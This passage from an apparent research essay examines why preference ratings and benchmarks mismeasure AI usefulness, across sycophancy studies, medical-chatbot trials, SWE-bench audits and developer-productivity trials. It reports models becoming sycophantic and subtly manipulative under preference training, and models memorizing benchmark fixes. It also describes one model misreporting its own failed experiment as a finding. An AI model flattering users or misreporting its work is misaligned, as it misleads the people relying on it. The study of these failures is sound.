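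The first premise is the most doubtful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tests it indirectly with factual questions to which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored all of them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on only about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more honest on others. Still, one model agreed with users' mistakes more often overall after preference training than before.

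Annotators may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures this but doesn't test it. The stronger bias would affect thumbs-up clicks and votes on Arena, but usually not the ratings of paid annotators, who rate answers to other people's prompts. Checking whether annotators agree with each other won't reveal a bias they share, a point *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes about a related problem.

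Two cases suggest that the choice of signal matters a great deal. OpenAI's main reward signal had kept sycophancy down until the company added users' clicks and made other changes. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to draw out disempowering answers, then used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Picking from more replies did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. Users' raw ratings had favoured disempowering conversations, while this reward model was roughly neutral and so did not discourage them.

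Developers could subtract points whenever an answer agrees with a false statement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. But developers need to know which statements are false, and they need software that can distinguish agreement from tactful neutrality. Williams and colleagues tried a related approach, using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

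### Asking people later

In the imaginary shop, the chatbot that served people well had learned from later ratings. Collecting such ratings from real customers would be slow and could expose them to losses, so Liang and colleagues used simulated customers. A language model played the customer, made a purchase, and was shown whether the product was suitable before it gave a rating. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings instead, the simulated customers became more satisfied during training, but the value of their purchases fell below zero. Training on later ratings increased both satisfaction and the value of purchases.

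The method also helped a little on tests outside the shop setting. The chatbot trained on later ratings scored 0.50 on a test of whether models make things up, compared with 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model. The differences on a test of sycophancy were much smaller.

Later ratings are most useful when the outcome is plain to the person giving them. A customer can easily find out whether a television has 8K resolution, but someone who didn't apologise to a friend may never learn how the friend would have responded. Sharma and colleagues found that most people who had acted on false beliefs after talking to Claude still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. If asked again a month later, they might well give another thumbs-up. When the outcome isn't plain to the user, developers need some evidence besides the user's opinion.

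### How the models of 2026 score

Developers now test for sycophancy more often, but it hasn't disappeared. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the one their participants used, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

Progress within one company can be uneven. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 models had an average sycophancy score of 1.43. The score worsened to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then improved to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from Gemini 2.0's. Anthropic reports a small improvement from Claude Opus 5, which scored 1.77 in the company's automated audits, to Opus 5.5, which scored 1.60, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better (*Verbal tics in frontier language models*, 2026).

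The two sets of scores come from different tests, so they can't show whether Claude is less sycophantic than Gemini. Anthropic's audit checks for excessive praise, agreement or apology that the user didn't ask for. Conlon and Schwardmann also counted which arguments a model brought up. A model with a sober tone could do well on Anthropic's audit while still raising mostly arguments for what the user already wanted to do.

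## Test performance and help to a user: the case of medical advice

Developers can avoid relying on users' opinions of an answer by checking whether it is right. Medicine has many questions with known answers, and language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But an exam writer has already picked out the relevant facts and stated them clearly. The man with the headache has to do that himself, and then decide what to do about the reply.

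An exam score measures how well a model answers when the question includes all the relevant facts. A person's results with the same model also depend on what they tell it and whether they recognise good advice.

### The same ten cases, with and without a person

Bean and colleagues measured both test performance and help to users in their trial of 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until all three agreed on the best of five actions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider.

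Participants imagined having the symptoms. The team randomly assigned them to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, choosing an action and naming the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses in total.

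| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

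The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group succeeded. The groups didn't differ significantly in their choice of action. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was.

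The fall from about 95% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. Choice of action is a fairer comparison because people and models each give exactly one answer, and it also matters more to a patient. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, so they would often have given bad advice even with all the facts.

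With 600 responses per group, the trial could also easily have failed to detect a small benefit, such as a true improvement of five percentage points in choosing the right action. On their website, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That fits their results on naming conditions but goes further than their results on choosing an action.

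### Where the right answer got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when given the full scenario, partly because users left things out. In the team's sample of 30 users, 16 sent incomplete first messages, and only seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario asked about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

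The two participants who got opposite advice about a brain bleed had both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only the one GPT-4o sent to emergency care had said the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about this, because patients often don't know which details matter.

The models also made mistakes. Two replies focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another gave a UK participant part of a US phone number to call, and then the Australian emergency number.

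Participants often left relevant conditions out of their final answers even when a chatbot had mentioned them, and named relevant conditions only about half as often as the chatbots did. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained their decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

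This second loss was larger, at more than 30 percentage points against about 26 for the first. So a chatbot that asked better questions might still leave many people with the wrong answer unless it also gave clearer advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) describes a reply that gave a dizzy user self-care advice, a warning about when to seek urgent care and a request for more information. A grader checking whether the reply mentions urgent care would pass it, but the user might not know which part to act on.

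### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores on a topic were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

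Some of this mismatch may be noise, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on brain bleeds. With only three models, the comparison is mostly between topics. It shows that a model's high exam score on gallstones is poor evidence that people with gallstones will get good help from it, but it leaves open whether a model with much better scores on every topic would help people more.

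In the other check, GPT-4o played the patient. It received the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the human participants. It chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human participants' rates.

Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which cases people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten attempts or in none, while real people's choices varied. When simulated patients' accuracy in choosing an action was ten points higher, real people's was only two or three points higher. Their accuracy in naming conditions had no relationship to real people's. A more realistic simulation might do better, but developers would need results from real people to confirm it.

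### Acted symptoms and a well-equipped control group

Nobody in the trial was ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. A real patient can bend their neck to check whether it is stiff, and has much more reason to try hard than someone earning £2.25. But a real patient may also be frightened, and has to describe their symptoms unaided, whereas participants could borrow the doctors' descriptions.

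Chatbots were no better than the search engines and good public health website that the control group could use, but they might still help someone who has neither, or who can't find the right page. The same comparison would be harder to run now. AI summaries in search results were in limited use in 2024, but a control group using a search engine today would probably also read advice from a language model.

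### Newer models on written cases

The models in the trial are two years old, but one of its researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 of OpenAI's models on 45 written cases. The best model was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall.

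In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI developed alongside its HealthBench benchmark and launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

This figure comes from only two medical problems, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned one man's asthma attack. In that case, ChatGPT Health's responses described his raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but then treated it as insufficient proof that his breathing was about to fail. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and all 128 responses correctly identified the urgency. The product seems reliable when an emergency is obvious from the start, but much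 less so when the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) found similar problems when it tested GPT-5.5 and two other current models on patients' questions about breathing problems. The answers were often accurate, but some underestimated the urgency or contained major safety errors in high-risk cases.

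These studies tested models without users, so they are better at revealing dangers than at ruling them out. As Ramaswamy and colleagues argue, a product that gives the wrong advice about a complete, clearly written case is unlikely to do better when a patient leaves out half the symptoms. But a perfect score on written cases wouldn't show that patients get good advice. Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time when tested without users, yet the people who used it still did badly.

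### Systems that lead the questioning

If users don't know what to mention, a chatbot can ask them questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a chatbot trained to do this. It asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a blinded comparison, 130 people tried both on their own health questions and rated the questioning version as more helpful and better tailored to them.

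In an earlier round of interviews, the chatbot asked questions, but only one of ten participants answered them directly, because they were buried in long replies. One participant thought they were "rhetorical questions". The team then put the chatbot's answer in a separate column, so that the questions appeared by themselves in the conversation. The team's comparison changed both the chatbot and the layout, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also measured only what people thought of the conversation, and they had no clear preference about which version to use in future.

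Google's AMIE conducts a whole medical interview. It keeps a list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, which it uses to choose the next question. Before giving its assessment, it summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 98 patients at a Boston clinic chat with a version built on Gemini 2.5 up to five days before seeing a doctor.

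Eight weeks later, the team checked the patients' records for a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven suggestions had included that diagnosis in 90% of cases, with it at the top in 56%. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. The researchers report that a supervisor clarified or corrected something on three occasions, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives the number as up to six.

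This suggests that a chatbot can get the facts it needs from real patients, which didn't happen in many of the conversations in Bean and colleagues' trial. But clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, so the man with the headache couldn't have taken part. The patients' doctors also read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnoses, which could have made them agree with AMIE more often. This matters most in the 52 cases where no test confirmed the diagnosis, although AMIE's accuracy was only somewhat lower in the other 46. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether patients made better decisions.

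Most general chatbots are probably worse interviewers than AMIE. In *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), models interviewed simulated psychiatric patients who revealed information only when the conversation reached the right topic. Human experts scored 82% on the interview measure, GPT-5.5 scored 69%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 30%. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) instead describes a chatbot that follows flowcharts from the American Medical Association, which it did correctly 99% of the time. Both studies used simulated conversations, so they don't show how the systems would perform with real patients.

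### Trials that measured effects on patients

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest benefit, from a trial in China. Researchers randomly assigned 2,069 hospital patients to see a specialist directly or to use a chatbot called PreA first, either alone or with a staff member's help. PreA asked patients about their symptoms for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA alone, 29% less than the 4.4 minutes for those who didn't use it. Patients who used it alone also rated ease of communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

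Specialists rated PreA's reports more than twice as highly as the control group's, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings. A shorter consultation helps the patient only if the doctor misses nothing. The researchers found no detectable change in doctors' clinical notes, which is reassuring, but the main results don't include whether patients got better.

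People used PreA differently from the models in Bean and colleagues' study. The chatbot led the questioning, and its suggestions went to a specialist, so patients didn't have to pick the right diagnosis from a list. PreA didn't succeed by using a more advanced model than Bean and colleagues used, since it ran on a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

Teaching people to use a chatbot may also help. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave half of 2,113 people in China video lessons of up to 30 seconds on things like how to start the conversation. These people showed more awareness of their health needs in their chats, with an average score of 2.95 compared with 2.34 for the others. Both groups used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either group did better than it would have with ordinary care.

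*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of the care that users of a dedicated symptom-assessment platform intended to seek and the care they received. The study found that the platform reduced users' uncertainty and led them to use health services more appropriately. Choosing what care to seek is close to the decision that Bean and colleagues studied, although a dedicated platform may work very differently from a general chatbot.

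The largest of these trials measured health directly, but its tool advised clinicians. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Clinical officers provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days.

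Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Clinicians with the tool kept better records, and experts were more likely to judge these clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

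Here too, good advice often went unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert, and considered its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Medical training evidently doesn't guarantee that people will act on a model's good advice, though busy clinicians may have had reasons that weren't in the records.

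A larger trial might have found a benefit but would have been very expensive. Treatment failures were rare, and deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, with 33 in the whole trial. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest change in these events would take more than 100,000 patients. Most developers can't run trials of that size for each new model, but a trial like the one by Bean and colleagues needs only written scenarios and about a thousand volunteers.

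## Passed tests and usable work: the case of software

Software looks like an easier case than medicine, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. To test a coding model, developers give it a bug to fix and run automatic tests on the result. They count the bug as fixed if every test passes, so nobody has to say which answer they prefer.

Working code isn't always usable. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes go in. Somebody who has fixed a bug sends them a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and comment on. The maintainers can merge it or ask for improvements, and they may turn down a fix that passes all the tests if it is hard to read or breaks something the tests don't cover. Even a fix they accept may not have saved anyone time, if the developer spent an hour explaining the bug to the model and another correcting its code.

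A maintainer may therefore reject a model's code even though it passes the tests, and code that a maintainer accepts may not have saved the developer any time. Researchers have measured test results, maintainer acceptance and developer time, and the results differ a good deal.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is an issue (a user's report of a bug or missing feature) that a person has since fixed. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass, which guards against patches that break other things.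 The model gets credit only if every test passes.

These tests came from the same pull requests as the human fixes. Developers wrote them to check one particular solution and had no reason to allow for others. As a result, some correct patches failed the tests, and some issues were too vague for anyone to guess what the tests would require.

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove these problems. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The engineers were annotators, like the people who checked photographs for Burmese cats, but they had the harder job of judging whether a good programmer who had read only the issue could write a patch that the tests would accept.

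### Why OpenAI stopped using it

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

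One of the faulty problems comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request that its diagram-drawing feature show the types programmers have written into their code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human author chose and that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that does the same job under a different name fails immediately. Tests were too strict in this way for 35.5% of the audited problems. Another 18.8% had tests for things that weren't requested in the issue. In a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the human author had fixed three bugs at once. The benchmark describes only one of them but tests for all three.

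Each of these problems had passed review by three experts in 2024. Problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to be faulty, as with the ImageNet photographs that every model got wrong, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, so the benchmark could measure very little improvement beyond 80.9%.

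More worryingly, models did solve some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django added this setting around version 4.1. The projects and their histories are public, so the answer, or something close to it, was evidently in the model's training data.

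OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each problem and find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some fixes or descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than the problem's identifier, reproduced a fix, including the line numbers.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and engineers working in groups of five found 249.

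If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes, while others have tests that reject correct fixes. Because these faults raise scores on some tasks and lower them on others, adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct a model's score.

### What maintainers would accept

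OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mostly concerned good patches that fail the tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, examined whether maintainers would want patches that pass them. Its review, published in March 2026, used patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Four were Anthropic's, because Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history.

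METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches, mixed in with 47 by people, on GitHub, where they normally do this work. For each patch, they said whether they would accept it or ask for changes. METR didn't tell them who or what had written it.

The projects had merged all 47 human patches, but METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Much of the disagreement seems to be a matter of judgement about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Without this comparison, a reader might have blamed the models for every rejection, including those that human work would also have received.

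METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, the adjusted rate is:

34% / 68% = 50%

The model does half as well as the people whose fixes the projects used. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates. Before the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

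These two gaps are enough to estimate the rates. If t is the average test score and m is the average share of issues with an acceptable patch, then t − m = 34.9 and t − m/0.68 = 24.2. This gives a test score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. According to METR's summary, roughly half of the test-passing patches are unfit to merge. These averages suggest the share is about four in ten after the adjustment and six in ten before it.

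The adjustment is imprecise because 47 patches are too few to measure the human rate well. The true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, so the adjusted rate for the model in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of the projects, and accepted them more readily. That would make the models look worse than they are.

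Maintainers refused some working patches for poor quality, because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. They refused others for real bugs that the tests had missed, where the patch didn't properly fix the issue or broke something else. The mix of reasons varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. A developer could finish such a patch much more easily, so the newer model was more useful than its acceptance rate suggests.

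METR cautions that each model had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas a person who submits a patch usually gets comments and tries again. It expects better instructions to fix many of the complaints about quality. The review also covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 issues, and most of the issues are small, with human fixes of about 17 lines. The newest model reviewed, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

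Test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates. But when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. There is therefore no good evidence that the gap was growing, as it might if developers were learning to pass tests without writing better code.

### Whether AI saves developers time

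METR had measured time directly a year earlier, in a trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

The slowdown surprised METR, because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The maintainers' review makes it a little easier to understand. If many of a model's working patches need revision before maintainers will accept them, a developer who starts from one still has reading and rewriting to do.

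*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. This is an easy mistake to make, because a developer sees the model write 50 lines in a few seconds but not how long the task would have taken her without it. She may also find checking code less tiring than writing it, and assume she is working faster.

For this reason, developers' estimates are poor evidence of how much time they save. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median worker reported that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The workers could be right, since the tools were much better by then, but people would probably have given positive answers in early 2025 too.

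The 19% describes the tools of early 2025 and shouldn't be read as a fact about AI today. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results beside the original one:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
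| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. But METR thinks the estimates probably understate how much AI helps, because by then many developers didn't want to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

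Leaving out even one such task can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If she leaves out the long task, the remaining nine take 18 hours either way, and the trial shows no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some didn't finish all the tasks for which they weren't allowed AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

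METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The developers' refusal to work without AI is evidence that they strongly prefer to use it. It is weaker evidence that AI makes them faster, because developers in the first trial also liked the tools that were slowing them down.

### Two groups with different models

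If developers won't work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and compare one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All of them had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). Each participant had eight hours of working time, not counting time when the AI worked alone.

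People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. That is a speed-up of 1.8 times, or 45% less working time.

The design avoids several of the earlier trial's problems. There was only one task, so nobody could hold back an awkward one. METR compared how long each group took to reach the same result, so neither group could save time by doing worse work.

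The pilot doesn't show how either group would have done without AI, so its results aren't comparable with the 19% slowdown. It also used only one task, with a single number to improve, and models tend to do well when success is so easy to check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR's test tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

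From 12 June to 1 July 2026, a US export control directive left every customer without access to Fable 5. The best model still available was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the suspension to estimate how much access to Fable 5 mattered, by tracking what share of developers' pull requests their projects merged.

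Developers who had never used Fable 5 served as the control group. If, for example, the merge rate of Fable 5's users had fallen by three points during the suspension and the control group's had fallen by two, then two of the three points would presumably have some other cause, such as the summer holidays, and the loss of Fable 5 would account for the third. This reasoning holds only if the two groups' merge rates would have changed by the same amount without the suspension. The study also examined what happened when developers upgraded to a newer model, but that evidence is weaker because they chose when to switch.

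As the title states, the higher-scoring models didn't get more work done. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's pilot, because a merge rate doesn't measure speed. Someone who has to use a weaker model may spend longer correcting its code before submitting it, or put off the hardest changes until the better model is available again. In both cases, the projects would still merge the same share of pull requests. The models in the pilot were also further apart, since Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 4.8.

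A merge may also be weak evidence that code is usable if developers approve their own work. The researchers therefore checked, for 2,019 of the pull requests, which account had merged the change and whether anyone else had approved it.

Counting merged code can also make AI look too useful. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In an argument listed among METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa estimates from this that coding agents alone make the company's researchers more than twice as productive, which is a big effect but far short of eightfold. When code is easier to produce, people write things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a chart that three colleagues look at once. A developer might produce that chart 20 times faster and be hardly any more useful to her employer. METR therefore distinguishes the speed-up on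 tasks people already did, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tried to measure usefulness by giving models its own employees' tasks. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff marked the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

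The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It limited the length of their replies so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who used that report would have to find the mistake and rerun the experiment, however good the rest of the report was.

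Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models, and again none met its standard. As Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would send back.

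A single index can also hide what each model is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company choosing a model mainly for programming could therefore have picked the worse one by looking only at the overall score.

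The October round of Epoch's test had only 11 tasks, so one task could change a model's average by up to nine points. Epoch also judged the work by its own standards, and another employer might have marked it differently. The results are good evidence that the models at the top of a benchmark index can fall short of an employer's standard, but weak evidence about which model would do best for another employer.

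Epoch also found work that a model could do. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step. A jump in usefulness like this is hard to see in an average score. A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a task may save an employee some corrections, but once its work is reliably acceptable, she no longer has to do the task at all.

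### What the benchmarks predicted

Benchmarks correctly showed the direction of progress. In METR's review, maintainers accepted more patches from the later models, as the test scores would suggest, though far fewer than passed the tests. People worked faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. In October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on both Epoch's index and that month's test of real work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the abilities needed for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

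The scores were much less informative about how much usable work a model would produce. A model that passed the tests on 58% of issues would have satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, and nobody could have calculated the second figure from the first. In early 2025, models that could on their own solve about half of SWE-bench Verified made experienced developers slower. An employer who wants to know how many hours a model will save has to measure the hours, preferably without relying on developers' impressions of their own speed.

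Small differences between models' scores are the least reliable. About 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, so if two models score ten points apart, some of that difference may come from which broken tasks each one happened to pass. A company choosing between them would probably learn more by giving both a dozen jobs that its staff have already done and having those staff mark the results.

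## Needs: whether satisfying preferences is enough

The maintainers who reviewed AI patches knew what their projects needed, but people who ask a chatbot for advice often don't know what they need. A developer could therefore satisfy their preferences perfectly without meeting their needs. How serious this problem is depends on what a need is, which philosophers have disputed for decades.

### Wanting and needing

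A person can need something she doesn't want, because her wants depend on her beliefs and tastes and her needs depend on what would harm her. Suppose a woman has untreated type 1 diabetes. It makes her very thirsty, and she wants a bottle of lemonade. She has never heard of insulin, so she doesn't want it, but she will die without it. A year later, when she is used to treatment, she injects too much by mistake and her blood sugar falls dangerously low. Now she needs the lemonade, even if she no longer likes it.

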